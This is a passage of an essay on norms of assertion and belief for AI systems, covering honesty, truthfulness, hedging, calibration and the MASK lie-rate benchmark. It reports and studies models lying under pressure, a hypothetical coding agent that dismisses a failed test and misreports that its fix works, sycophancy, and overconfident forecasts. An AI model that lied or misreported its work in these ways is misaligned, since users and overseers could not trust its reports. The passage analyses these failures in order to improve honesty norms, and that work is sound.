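The knowledge rule fits the common reactions to Moore's sentence and the lottery ticket but not to Stella, while the truth rule and Lackey's rule fit only the reaction to Stella. Each side therefore has to account for the reactions its rule doesn't fit, and much of the argument has been about whether Stella really asserts something she doesn't believe.

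John Turri tested this by giving people stories like Stella's. Tebben recounts in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm* that most of them thought the character believed what she told the class, even when the story stated that she didn't. Tebben replies that people who reject a premise of the story can't tell us whether an assertion without belief is proper. Turri also suggested that Stella speaks only on behalf of her school. Tebben answers with the example of Bruno, whose depression makes him believe that his life will be miserable. Bruno looks at his loving family and stable job, and tells his wife that his future will be happy. He speaks for himself and follows the evidence, but doesn't believe what he says.

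Another way to save the knowledge rule is to deny that knowledge requires belief. Pascal Engel suggested that speakers like Stella accept what they assert, meaning that they use it as a premise. L. Jonathan Cohen and Keith Lehrer held that at least some knowledge requires acceptance rather than belief, so Stella could know that humans evolved. Tebben thinks that knowledge requires neither, only a commitment to the truth of the claim. These proposals are a problem for anyone who hopes to use the knowledge rule to govern an AI's beliefs, because if Stella can know something while believing the opposite, a model could obey the rule while its beliefs were badly wrong.

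### Which rules reach back into belief

A careless but sincere speaker follows the belief rule but breaks the knowledge rule. Suppose the biased agent's fix happens to work. Its report is then sincere and true, but the agent doesn't know that the fix works, because being nearly finished is no reason to dismiss a failed test. Of the four rules, the report breaks only the knowledge rule and Lackey's rule.

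Careful speakers can also break the knowledge rule. The careful agent, which reran the failed test many times, still breaks it if its fix turns out not to work, since nobody can know something false. Defenders of the rule reply that a speaker who reasonably took herself to know has an excuse. Critics object that this adds to the senses in which an assertion can be proper. For AI systems, the excuse would often be needed to distinguish the careful agent from the biased one, since both have asserted a falsehood. Deciding which of them has an excuse requires examining how each arrived at its belief, and that applies a belief-level norm even if the official rule is about assertion.

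Lackey's rule separates the two agents without appealing to an excuse, because it was reasonable for the careful agent to believe that the fix works and unreasonable for the biased one. But the rule concerns what the speaker's evidence supports rather than what she believes, and Stella can follow it because she sees clearly what the evidence supports. The biased agent has misjudged the failed test, so if a developer instructed it to report only what its evidence supports, it could sincerely try to comply and still write "the fix works".

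Philosophers do not agree that assertion has a single rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* describes proposals that the standard varies with context, so a speaker sometimes needs knowledge and sometimes only justified belief. It also reports an objection to comparing assertion with games: chess players rarely disagree about the rules and can settle disputes with a rulebook, whereas philosophers argue about the rules of assertion by appealing to intuitions about odd sentences. The lack of a rulebook matters less for AI, because a developer can write one. She can ask which rule would serve users best, and for that purpose the biased agent is a more important case than the lottery ticket, since hearing that a ticket will lose is unlikely to harm anyone.

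### Hedging

The lottery player could avoid the problem by saying that her ticket will almost certainly lose. Phrases like "probably" and "I think" let a speaker make a weaker claim than a flat assertion, and a good hedge expresses as much confidence as the speaker has.

A coding agent might report, "The fix probably works, but one test failed once and I haven't rerun it." The programmer learns roughly how sure the agent is and what she could do to become surer. Another agent might end every report with "This code may contain errors." That is always true, and it may help the agent's developer when a customer complains, but the programmer learns nothing from it about this fix.

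Attaching the same disclaimer to every fix can lead a programmer to release fixes she should hold back. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.95 in half of its fixes and 0.55 in the other half, and these credences are well calibrated. If it gives them all the same disclaimer, the programmer knows only that about 75 per cent of them work, since (0.95 + 0.55)/2 = 0.75. If a fix is worth releasing only when its chance of working is above 0.7, she will release them all, including the weaker half. If the agent instead wrote "almost certainly works" for the stronger half and "might work" for the weaker half, she would release the first group and check the second.

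One can therefore test a hedge by checking whether the wording changes when the agent's confidence changes. But an agent with badly formed beliefs can pass this test. If wishful thinking has raised the biased agent's credence from 0.3 to 0.95, "almost certainly works" accurately reports an inflated credence. Rules on hedging usefully show listeners how confident a speaker is, but they do not ensure that the confidence is justified.

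### Truthfulness and honesty in *Truthful AI*

Evans and colleagues, in *Truthful AI*, define three properties that a system can have. In their strictest forms, they are:

- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, it believes S.
- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.
- Truthful: for every S, if the system states S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it believes whatever it states, and whatever it believes is true. So every false statement involves a failure of honesty, a delusion or both. The lying agent's false report is a failure of honesty, and the biased agent's is a delusion.

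A truthful system could still be dishonest and deluded. Stella, for example, teaches true things about evolution while holding a false belief about it. Evans and colleagues think a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest too. This is plausible, because a system that disbelieved what it said would need an unusual way to keep saying true things, such as Stella's deference to the scientific evidence.

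A system that believes nothing and says nothing is perfectly honest, undeluded and truthful, so Evans and colleagues add that developers must also aim for usefulness.

They distinguish this narrow truthfulness from a broader kind, which also requires a system to be clear, well calibrated and open about the limits of its knowledge, and not to mislead with true statements. They want AI systems to have these qualities but consider them too vague to enforce, so they propose a standard against false statements, particularly negligent ones. A statement is negligent if a system of its time should have recognised it as too likely to be false. Under this standard, a statement that is more than 50 per cent likely to be true could still be unacceptable if its wording expresses much more confidence than is warranted.

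They also redefine lying so that it does not depend on belief. Under their definition, an AI lies when it makes a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. If reinforcement taught an agent to write "the fix works" because graders liked the phrase, a false report could count as a lie whether or not the agent believed it. This definition avoids having to determine what a system believes, but it puts some biased agents in the same category as the lying agent.

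They prefer truthfulness to honesty partly because an honesty standard creates an incentive to adopt convenient beliefs, and partly because it may be unclear whose beliefs count. They imagine a company spokesperson who sincerely says something her colleagues know to be false. We might say that the company lied, although she did not. Similarly, an AI product could contain many models that pass messages to one another, and it might produce a false statement without any one of them contradicting its own beliefs. Under a truthfulness standard, the company that built the product could still be responsible if the system as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood.

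### True answers that mislead

Mary has recently started dating John. He asks her whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but Mary also went on a date with Valentino the night before.

Mary's answer is true, she believes it, and she presumably knows it, so it satisfies all four rules above. Yet it is plainly dishonest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues use the case to argue that honesty is neither truthfulness nor saying what one believes. They tie honesty instead to the objective reasons an act gives for trust, which count even if the listener misjudges them. A truth so surprising that the listener takes it for a lie is therefore still honest, and Mary's answer is still dishonest even if John is satisfied with it.

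To apply this to speech, they use the work of the philosopher H. P. Grice. Grice held that people in a conversation normally follow a Cooperative Principle, under which they contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. When the purpose is to exchange information, this means following four maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Don't say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
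- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Several researchers have identified honesty with the maxim of Quality. Mary follows that maxim but breaks the maxim of Quantity, because she gives less information than John's question called for. Evans and colleagues propose a different remedy for such cases, called truthfulness amplification. A user who suspects that an answer is misleading can ask a truthful system whether a trusted third party would judge it misleading. This could work well, but only for users who think to ask.

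The maxim of Quality already contains a rule about evidence, but Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add Consideration as a fifth maxim because evidence that is good enough for the speaker may not be good enough for the listener. Suppose Norma has read the weather report and reasonably believes that it won't rain. Bob, who is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain, asks her about the weather. Norma should hedge, because she knows that some of her well-founded beliefs turn out to be false and that Bob would not stake his safety on this one if he considered that. If Bob only wanted to know whether to take an umbrella on a short walk, she could say that it won't rain. Her belief is equally justified in both conversations, so the example supports having separate standards for belief and assertion.

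Another of their examples is closer to the biased agent. Suze wants her friend Jeremy to be happy, and he asks her whether a piece of music he has composed is good enough to show a producer. Without realising it, she attends only to its strengths and comes to believe it is great. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues say she satisfies Quality, since the evidence she has noticed supports her belief. She breaks Consideration, because she knows she tends to be sycophantic and often can't tell when it is happening. Given what is at stake, Jeremy would not rely on her opinion if he knew this.

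Their verdict depends on what Suze knows about herself. Consideration depends on what the speaker has reason to believe, so if Suze didn't know she was prone to flattery, she could apparently call the music great and remain honest. Similarly, they describe a general who honestly predicts victory on the word of an unreliable oracle because she thinks her king trusts oracles too. Consideration therefore applies to a biased belief only when the speaker has some sign that something is wrong. For the biased agent, that sign is the failed test. An agent that never noticed the failure would be like a Suze who didn't know her own habits. Developers could narrow this gap by measuring a model's biases and telling the model about them, since a model that knows it is overconfident near the end of a task has a reason to warn the programmer.

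Honesty on this account also depends on the speaker's social role. Stella does not break Quality when she speaks as a teacher, because the lesson is not meant to convey her personal beliefs. She would be dishonest if she gave the same answer to a friend who asked what she thought about evolution. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that the roles of AI systems are unsettled, because people use the same model as a friend, a therapist and a research assistant, sometimes within one conversation. A programmer who asks an agent whether its fix works presumably wants its best judgment. It is harder to say what a user is entitled to expect from a model playing a salesman on a company's website.

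### Whether a model can assert anything

A liar commits herself to a claim, whereas someone who tells a joke or writes fiction does not. Williams and colleagues note that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models can make assertions in this sense. If speakers must answer for what they assert, models are odd candidates for making assertions, because it is unclear what a model would lose by being wrong.

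Its developer does have something to lose. In discussing whether Stella speaks for herself, Tebben considers a man who writes a television advertisement claiming that a toothpaste will freshen your breath. The toothpaste company asserts this, and the writer only helps. Perhaps an AI company similarly makes assertions through its model. The programmer could then hold the company to account, but the belief rule would be awkward to apply, because nobody at the company has any belief about her particular bug. Rules about truth or reasonable grounds are easier to adapt, because one can ask whether the report was true and whether the system had adequate evidence for it, whoever made the assertion.

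### MASK: measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that developers often present tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, which makes a model look more honest just because it knows more. Their benchmark measures accuracy and honesty separately. They define lying as stating something that differs from what one believes, intending the listener to accept it as true.

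Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 per cent. The test has three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt that puts it under pressure to say something false, for instance in a press statement.
2. Ask it about the same fact without the pressure, three times over. For yes-or-no claims, ask two further indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, treat them as the model's belief.
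3. Have another language model identify which answer each reply gives, then compare them by program.

A model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the known answer. A model can therefore have accurate beliefs and still lie, or honestly state a belief that is false.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among ten leading ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63.0 per cent. GPT-4o lied on 44.5 per cent. In a set of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Instructing one small model, Llama-2-7B, to be honest raised its honesty score by 12.2 percentage points, but it still lied often.

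They also checked the method by comparing the automated pipeline's labels with human labels on 150 examples, and the two agreed 86.4 per cent of the time. They then took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked about its earlier statement. In 83.6 per cent of cases, its answers matched their verdict on whether it had lied.

The honesty score is 1 minus the proportion of lies, so a model that evades every question scores 100 per cent, much like the silent system in *Truthful AI*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4 per cent, but none of the leading models gave an openly honest answer in more than 46 per cent of examples. The difference between a model's score and its rate of openly honest answers consists of evasions, refusals and cases where the model had no consistent belief.

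Scores have since risen. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on its models, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic calculated these in the same way, its models now lie far less under this kind of pressure. But Anthropic describes the later Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows some operators' instructions to assert claims it knows to be false.

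MASK compares what a model says with what it believes, but other studies of honesty measure other things. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice that models give. It presented them with dilemmas, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's work, and recorded which option they recommended. The models favoured the honest option about 80 per cent of the time when they had to answer at once, and more often when they reasoned first. But a model that recommends keeping quiet about the praise may be telling the user exactly what it thinks.

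MASK cannot detect when a belief is itself biased. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that might change a model's beliefs, such as those mentioning new evidence. But pressure might change a model's beliefs without any evidence, and MASK, like the definition of belief in *Telling FIBS*, would then count a sincere falsehood as a lie. GPT-4o's later admissions do not rule this out, since a model that had returned to its original belief would also disown its earlier statement.

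The opposite error occurs when the bias is present in both conversations. Suppose a laptop company trains a model on its own marketing, and the model comes to believe that the company's laptop runs for ten hours on a charge, although it has also read reliable reviews that report six. It claims ten hours both under pressure to make a sale and when asked neutrally. MASK would score it as honest but inaccurate, just like a model that had never seen the reviews. To tell the two apart, one could give both models equally reliable reviews of a rival's laptop, alongside the rival's equally optimistic marketing, and see whether the first model now believed the reviews.

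## Norms on belief: calibration, evidence thresholds and no wishful thinking

In an 1877 essay, the mathematician William Clifford told the story of a shipowner about to send an old ship across the Atlantic with passengers aboard. He had doubts about whether it was sound, but repairs would have been expensive and delayed the voyage, so he pushed the doubts aside until he sincerely believed the ship was safe. It sank, and he collected the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths because he had no right to believe what he did on the evidence before him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) recounts that Clifford then changed the ending so that the ship arrives safely, and judged the owner just as guilty.

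The shipowner is honest in the narrow sense that he could have told a passenger the ship was safe and meant it. His error came earlier, in how he formed that belief. The biased coding agent made the same kind of error when it dismissed a failed test because its task was nearly finished.

Clifford concluded that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence. Philosophers also credit him with a second principle, which forbids ignoring relevant evidence or dismissing it too easily. The second fits the biased agent better, since the agent had the evidence it needed and explained it away. Clifford's reasons were partly social, because people depend on one another's word and he thought that someone who is lax about small matters will become lax about important ones. This worry applies with some force to AI, because a model that reasons badly in one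 conversation will probably do so in millions of others.

William James replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that we have two duties, "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!", and that they can conflict. Someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but also misses every truth. James thought Clifford's preference for avoiding error came from a fear of being duped, and compared him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle rather than risk a wound. He argued that when evidence cannot settle a question, our hopes and fears may settle it, provided that the choice is live (both answers seem possible to us), forced (declining to choose amounts to choosing) and momentous. He added that believing something can help make it true. A few robbers can loot a train because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone, but if the passengers trusted one another to resist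 together, nobody would try to rob them.

None of this excuses the shipowner, who could have had his ship inspected. James recommended suspending judgment on most scientific questions, since nothing forces an early answer, and the coding agent can likewise rerun its test. The self-fulfilling beliefs James described are a harder case. An agent that is confident of finding a proof might search longer and therefore find one. But it could persist just as long by accepting, as a premise for its search, that a proof exists, while keeping its credence in line with the evidence.

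James also thought that good investigators care how their results turn out, and that the best are as nervous about being deceived as they are eager for one side to be right. A sensible rule against wishful thinking would therefore let an agent want its fix to work, as long as the desire doesn't affect how it weighs a failed test.

### Whether anyone can follow a rule about belief

If people can't choose what they believe, rules about belief seem unable to bind anyone. Alston asked his readers whether they could decide to believe that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain, even for a reward of 500 million dollars. James had made much the same point about trying to believe that the two one-dollar bills in your pocket add up to a hundred dollars.

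Boespflug and Jackson (2024), in *Doxastic Voluntarism*, describe Alston's distinction between four kinds of control. A person can picture a pink elephant simply by deciding to. She has some control over what she believes the first word on page 3 of a book is, because she can open the book and look. Over months, she may be able to change a belief by choosing what to read and whom to spend time with. She also influences beliefs she never set out to change, for instance by becoming more curious or open-minded. Most philosophers today deny that people have the first kind of control over their beliefs but generally accept that people have some indirect control.

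A minority think people can sometimes believe at will when the evidence is ambiguous. Carl Ginet gives the example of a driver who is fifty miles from home and decides to believe she locked the front door. If he is right, people have the most freedom to choose their beliefs in the cases where wishful thinking would be hardest to notice.

Even if belief is never voluntary, people can have duties to do things that affect it, such as gathering evidence and thinking about what they already know. Boespflug and Jackson describe someone who reads that the sea may rise 0.6 metres by 2100 and learned years ago that much of the island nation of Tuvalu lies lower than that. She may never connect the two facts. Similarly, an agent could have a failed test in its records and not consider what it implies about the fix. A rule could require the agent to review all its test results before concluding anything.

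Richard Feldman argued instead that people have some obligations simply because they occupy a role, including the role of a believer, whether or not they can directly control what they believe. In this sense, a programmer could say that an agent ought to have taken the failed test seriously without claiming that it could have chosen to.

Some philosophers hold that all norms on belief are norms of inquiry, which tell us how to find things out. *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* argues instead that norms of inquiry are more plausibly practical. The coding agent illustrates why one might separate the two kinds of norm. Rerunning the test takes time, so the agent may reasonably stop checking when a deadline is close. But stopping gives it no reason to believe that the fix works. Its credence should stay where the failed test left it, and it should tell the programmer that it didn't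 rerun the test.

Another, simpler answer for AI is that the rule can bind the developer. Bathroom scales cannot choose what weight they show, but their manufacturer is at fault if they always read three kilograms too low. A developer has something like Alston's long-range control over a model's beliefs, because she chooses the training data and what to reward. She may also have reason to suspect that her agent discounts failed tests when it has nearly finished a task. If she releases it without checking, her position is much like the shipowner's, regardless of what the agent can control.

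### Calibration and the Brier score

Developers most often check a model by measuring its calibration, or how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often score stated probabilities with the Brier score, which turns the Brier payment rule into a penalty. For each claim, they subtract 1 from the stated probability if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

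Suppose a model makes ten claims, of which seven are true. If it states a probability of 0.9 for each, it scores

(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²)/10 = (0.07 + 2.43)/10 = 0.25

If it states 0.7 for each, it scores

(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = (0.63 + 1.47)/10 = 0.21

The three confident mistakes account for nearly all of the first score. A model with no information that assigned 0.5 to every claim would also have scored 0.25, so in this example overconfidence cancels the benefit of correctly treating most of the claims as true.

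More generally, if a model states the same probability *x* for a group of claims, and a proportion *q* of them are true, its Brier score for the group is

(*x* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero when *x* equals *q*. In the example it is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, which is the difference between the two scores. The second term is the penalty for failing to distinguish the true claims in the group from the false ones.

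The second term shows why calibration is not enough. Suppose half of a large set of claims are true. A model that assigns 0.5 to every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone tell which claims are true, and it scores 0.25. Another model divides the claims into two equal groups. It assigns 0.8 to the claims in one group, of which 80 per cent are true, and 0.2 to those in the other, of which 20 per cent are true. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores better, at 0.16, because its probabilities help distinguish true claims from false ones. The first model follows James's rule to shun error but not his rule to believe truth.

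Good average calibration can also hide a bias. Suppose an agent reviews equal numbers of its own fixes and a colleague's, and gives every fix a 0.7 chance of working. If 60 per cent of its own fixes work and 80 per cent of the colleague's do, the agent is perfectly calibrated overall, but it overrates its own work and underrates the colleague's. A developer worried about motivated reasoning therefore has to measure calibration separately for claims in which the agent has a stake.

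### How well calibrated current models are

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for *ConfidenceBench* and put each one to 15 models three times. Some required careful arithmetic, some spatial reasoning, and some a particular word from a well-known book. A fourth group of questions was practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models gave an answer and a probability that it was right. With four options, a model that guesses at random and always gives a probability of 25 per cent should score 0.1875.

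Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question.

As ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out, the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. But this is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration diverge, because the model tied for the best Brier score to three decimal places, and the Brier score also rewards accuracy. The lowest-scoring models provide stronger evidence, since several were reasonably accurate but would have scored better by guessing and admitting it.

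Models that look things up before answering can be overconfident too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 per cent but was right about 82 per cent of the time. It gave almost every answer a confidence of at least 90 per cent, so a user could not have used the numbers to tell which answers needed checking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence levels. It was close to calibrated on the cleaner version of the task and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

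Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested forecasts about much harder problems. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave each one a probability of success and then spent up to three weeks on them. Khaitan and colleagues removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average forecast was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine.

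The model solved nine open conjectures, a considerable achievement, but its forecasts were poor. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, whereas a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored 0.25 and a constant forecast of 0.1 about 0.09. Still, the model did better on the problems it rated more highly. It solved 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least 0.75, and only 5 of the other 70. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71 per cent of the time. A mathematician who knew this record could use the forecasts to rank problems without taking the probabilities at face value.

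The experiment doesn't show that this was wishful thinking. The model often mistook a promising way of simplifying a problem for most of a proof, which could be a plain error of judgment. It also chose the problems, and anyone who picks the problems where her chances look best will tend to pick ones she overestimated, even if her estimates are right on average. This selection effect probably explains some of the gap, though a gap this large is hard to attribute to selection alone. One could learn more by asking the model to forecast another system's chances on the same problems.

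*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation of why models state falsehoods confidently. Some errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Many facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn, so it can get them wrong without any motive, simply because it has too little data. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

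Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" about such birthdays, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. When a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance, and it scores higher on average if the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to software pass a set of tests. The tenth gave partial credit, but could still rate an admission of ignorance below an answer containing invented facts. Developers who train their models to do well on such benchmarks may therefore be training them to guess instead of admitting ignorance.

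This explains a habit of speech better than it explains a bias in belief. A student who guesses in an exam need not believe her guess, and a model can likewise state an answer without hedging while giving it a credence of only 0.3. However, Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI result suggesting that later training can also affect the probabilities a model assigns. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after learning to predict text and less so after reinforcement learning. This was measured from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so learning to sound confident cannot fully explain the change. The change could still reflect a learned way of answering questions rather than a difference in what the model believes.

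### How much evidence is enough

Clifford's principle requires sufficient evidence, and it is natural to think that how much is sufficient depends on what one is going to do. Suppose that acting on a claim brings a gain *b* if the claim is true and a loss *c* if it is false, and that not acting brings neither. As with the decision to release code, acting on a claim with probability *p* is worthwhile only if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. Rearranged, this means that one should act only if

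*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

When the gain *b* and the loss *c* are equal, the bar is 0.5. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 99, the bar is 99/100 = 0.99. If a bank expects a faulty update to its payment software to cost 99 times as much as a working one would save, it should install the update only when it is more than 99 per cent sure that the update works.

The same formula quantifies the disagreement between Clifford and James. Clifford gives more weight to avoiding error, which corresponds to a large *c*, while James gives more weight to having the truth, which corresponds to a large *b*.

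Kalai and colleagues want to add such a threshold to the instructions of existing tests, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90 per cent confident. A right answer would score 1 point, "I don't know" would score 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the required confidence. The penalty is 9 points at *t* = 0.9 and 1 point at *t* = 0.5. This is the rule above with *b* = 1 and *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*), so answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above *t*. Ordinary grading sets *t* at 0, which makes any guess worthwhile. With the threshold stated, the same model could do well at every setting, as long as its confidence matches its chance of being right.

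These standards of evidence apply to acting and answering, and philosophers disagree about whether high stakes also call for stricter standards for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes moderate followers of Clifford who apply a strict standard to a military pilot's belief that a building is a legitimate target, or a health official's belief that a drug trial succeeded. They may accept much weaker evidence for an everyday belief, such as that there is still milk in the fridge.

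It is simpler to let the stakes set the bar for each decision than to let them set the bar for belief. Suppose a programmer wants to show a fix to a colleague and also to install it in a hospital's computers. The agent's credence that the fix works is 0.95, which is plenty for the first purpose and perhaps too little for the second. If the bar for belief depended on the stakes, the agent would have to both believe and not believe that the fix works, at the same moment and on the same evidence. If each decision has its own bar, the agent can just hold a credence of 0.95. A stakes-dependent bar for belief still has some appeal, because people tend to stop investigating what they already believe. A pilot who has made up his mind about a building, for example, may not look at it again.

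An agent that adjusted its credence to the stakes would also mislead the people who rely on it. Suppose a broken fix would do nine times as much harm as a working one would do good, so a programmer should release a fix only if the probability that it works is above 0.9. The agent's evidence supports a credence of 0.95, but it reports 0.8 because the stakes are high. The programmer then holds back a fix she should have released, because she and the agent have both allowed for the same risk.

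A fixed threshold for outright belief can also lead to inconsistent beliefs. If any claim given a credence above 0.99 counts as believed, someone could believe of every ticket in a million-ticket lottery that it will lose, while being certain that one of them will win. This is another reason to write belief-level norms in terms of credences where possible.

The stakes should affect how much evidence an agent collects. Suppose acting gains *b* = 1 if the agent is right and loses *c* = 99 if it is wrong. At a credence of 0.95, acting has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4, so the agent should hold back the fix. More tests might raise its credence above 0.99, where acting has a positive expected value, so they are worth a good deal of time. The question about the milk doesn't need tests because little depends on it. A reasonable rule for AI systems is to investigate more when more depends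 on the answer, but to change the credence only in response to what the investigation finds.

### A simple model of wishful thinking

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a credence, is easiest to state in odds. A credence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds by its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a test is three times as likely to pass when a fix works as when it doesn't, a pass multiplies the odds that the fix works by 3.

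One can model wishful thinking as an extra factor that multiplies the odds of a claim and depends on how welcome the claim is. Suppose a coding agent's evidence supports a credence of 0.2 that its fix works, and its wish to be finished contributes a factor of 6. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5, and the credence becomes 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The wish has the same effect as a test result that is six times more likely if the fix works than if it doesn't, although the agent never ran such a test. The agent can now sincerely report that its fix probably works.

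The same factor has different effects at different starting points:

| Credence the evidence supports | Credence after a factor of 6 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.991 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.01 |

Wishful thinking influences belief most when the evidence is mixed, and very little when the evidence is nearly conclusive. People can talk themselves into believing they locked the door, for example, but not that they own a second house.

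A strict threshold for action gives only partial protection against biased beliefs. If the threshold is a credence of 0.99, a bias would have to multiply an agent's odds by nearly 400 to make it act on evidence that supports 0.2. If the evidence supports 0.95, multiplying the odds by 6 is enough, which raises the credence by only about 0.04. In high-stakes work, an agent may already be fairly sure before it starts its final checks, so a bias too small to show up in most calibration studies could decide whether it acts.

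The bias can also build up gradually. If it multiplies an agent's odds by 1.2 at each of ten reasoning steps, the final odds will be about 6.2 times too high. A reader of the agent's reasoning might still find every step acceptable.

The model is a simplification, and a real system probably won't contain an explicit number for desirability. It is useful because one can estimate the factor from behaviour. If an agent with the same evidence in two cases reports a probability of 0.6 when success would let it finish and 0.2 when it has nothing to gain, the estimated factor is 6, the ratio of the two odds. Experiments on rationalisation in language models make broadly similar comparisons.

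### Predictable changes of mind

Another way to detect biased reasoning is to look at how credences change over time. A rational person's present credence should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she would already have reason to be more confident today.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that its fix works and is about to run a test. It thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the test will pass, which would raise its credence to 0.8. There is then a 60 per cent chance that the test will fail, and in that case its credence has to fall to 0.3, because

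0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5

The biased agent breaks this rule. It would count a pass in favour of the fix but dismiss a failure as a fluke, so its credence would rise to 0.8 after a pass and stay at 0.5 after a failure. Its average credence after the test would be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62. An observer could predict before the test that the agent's credence would rise on average, so the test was only partly a real check on its belief.

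Mathematicians call this the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to test language models. They looked for what they call belief entrenchment, a tendency for a model to move further towards whatever it already thought. For many questions, they recorded the model's belief *b* at one point in its reasoning and the change Δ*b* that followed, and then fitted a straight line:

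Δ*b* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*b*

The slope *β*₁ is the Martingale Score. It should be about zero if a model's initial beliefs don't predict how those beliefs change. A positive score means that claims the model initially rated likely gain more probability than claims it rated unlikely. With a score of 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.8 gains 0.06 more than one that starts at 0.2.

The study covered six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models predicted events, judged contested opinions from an internet forum where people ask others to change their minds, and decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Some instructions told the model to think critically, and others told it to stick to its first view. Another model read the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported each claim. On a small sample, these ratings correlated fairly well with those of two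 human evaluators (0.88 and 0.72).

With ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive scores. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. The scores are per reasoning step, so the effect could add up over a long chain of thought. Telling models to think critically made no clear difference overall. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none, which suggests that developers cannot remove this kind of bias through instructions alone.

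On the forecasting questions, more predictable changes went with worse Brier scores. Predictable changes can also come from good reasoning. A model might start too cautiously, giving 0.6 to claims that are true 80 per cent of the time, and then reason its way to 0.8, correcting the fault in its first answers. If this were the usual explanation, more predictable changes should go with better forecasts. For decisions about papers, He and colleagues could not show a link with accuracy, possibly because the real decisions were themselves unreliable.

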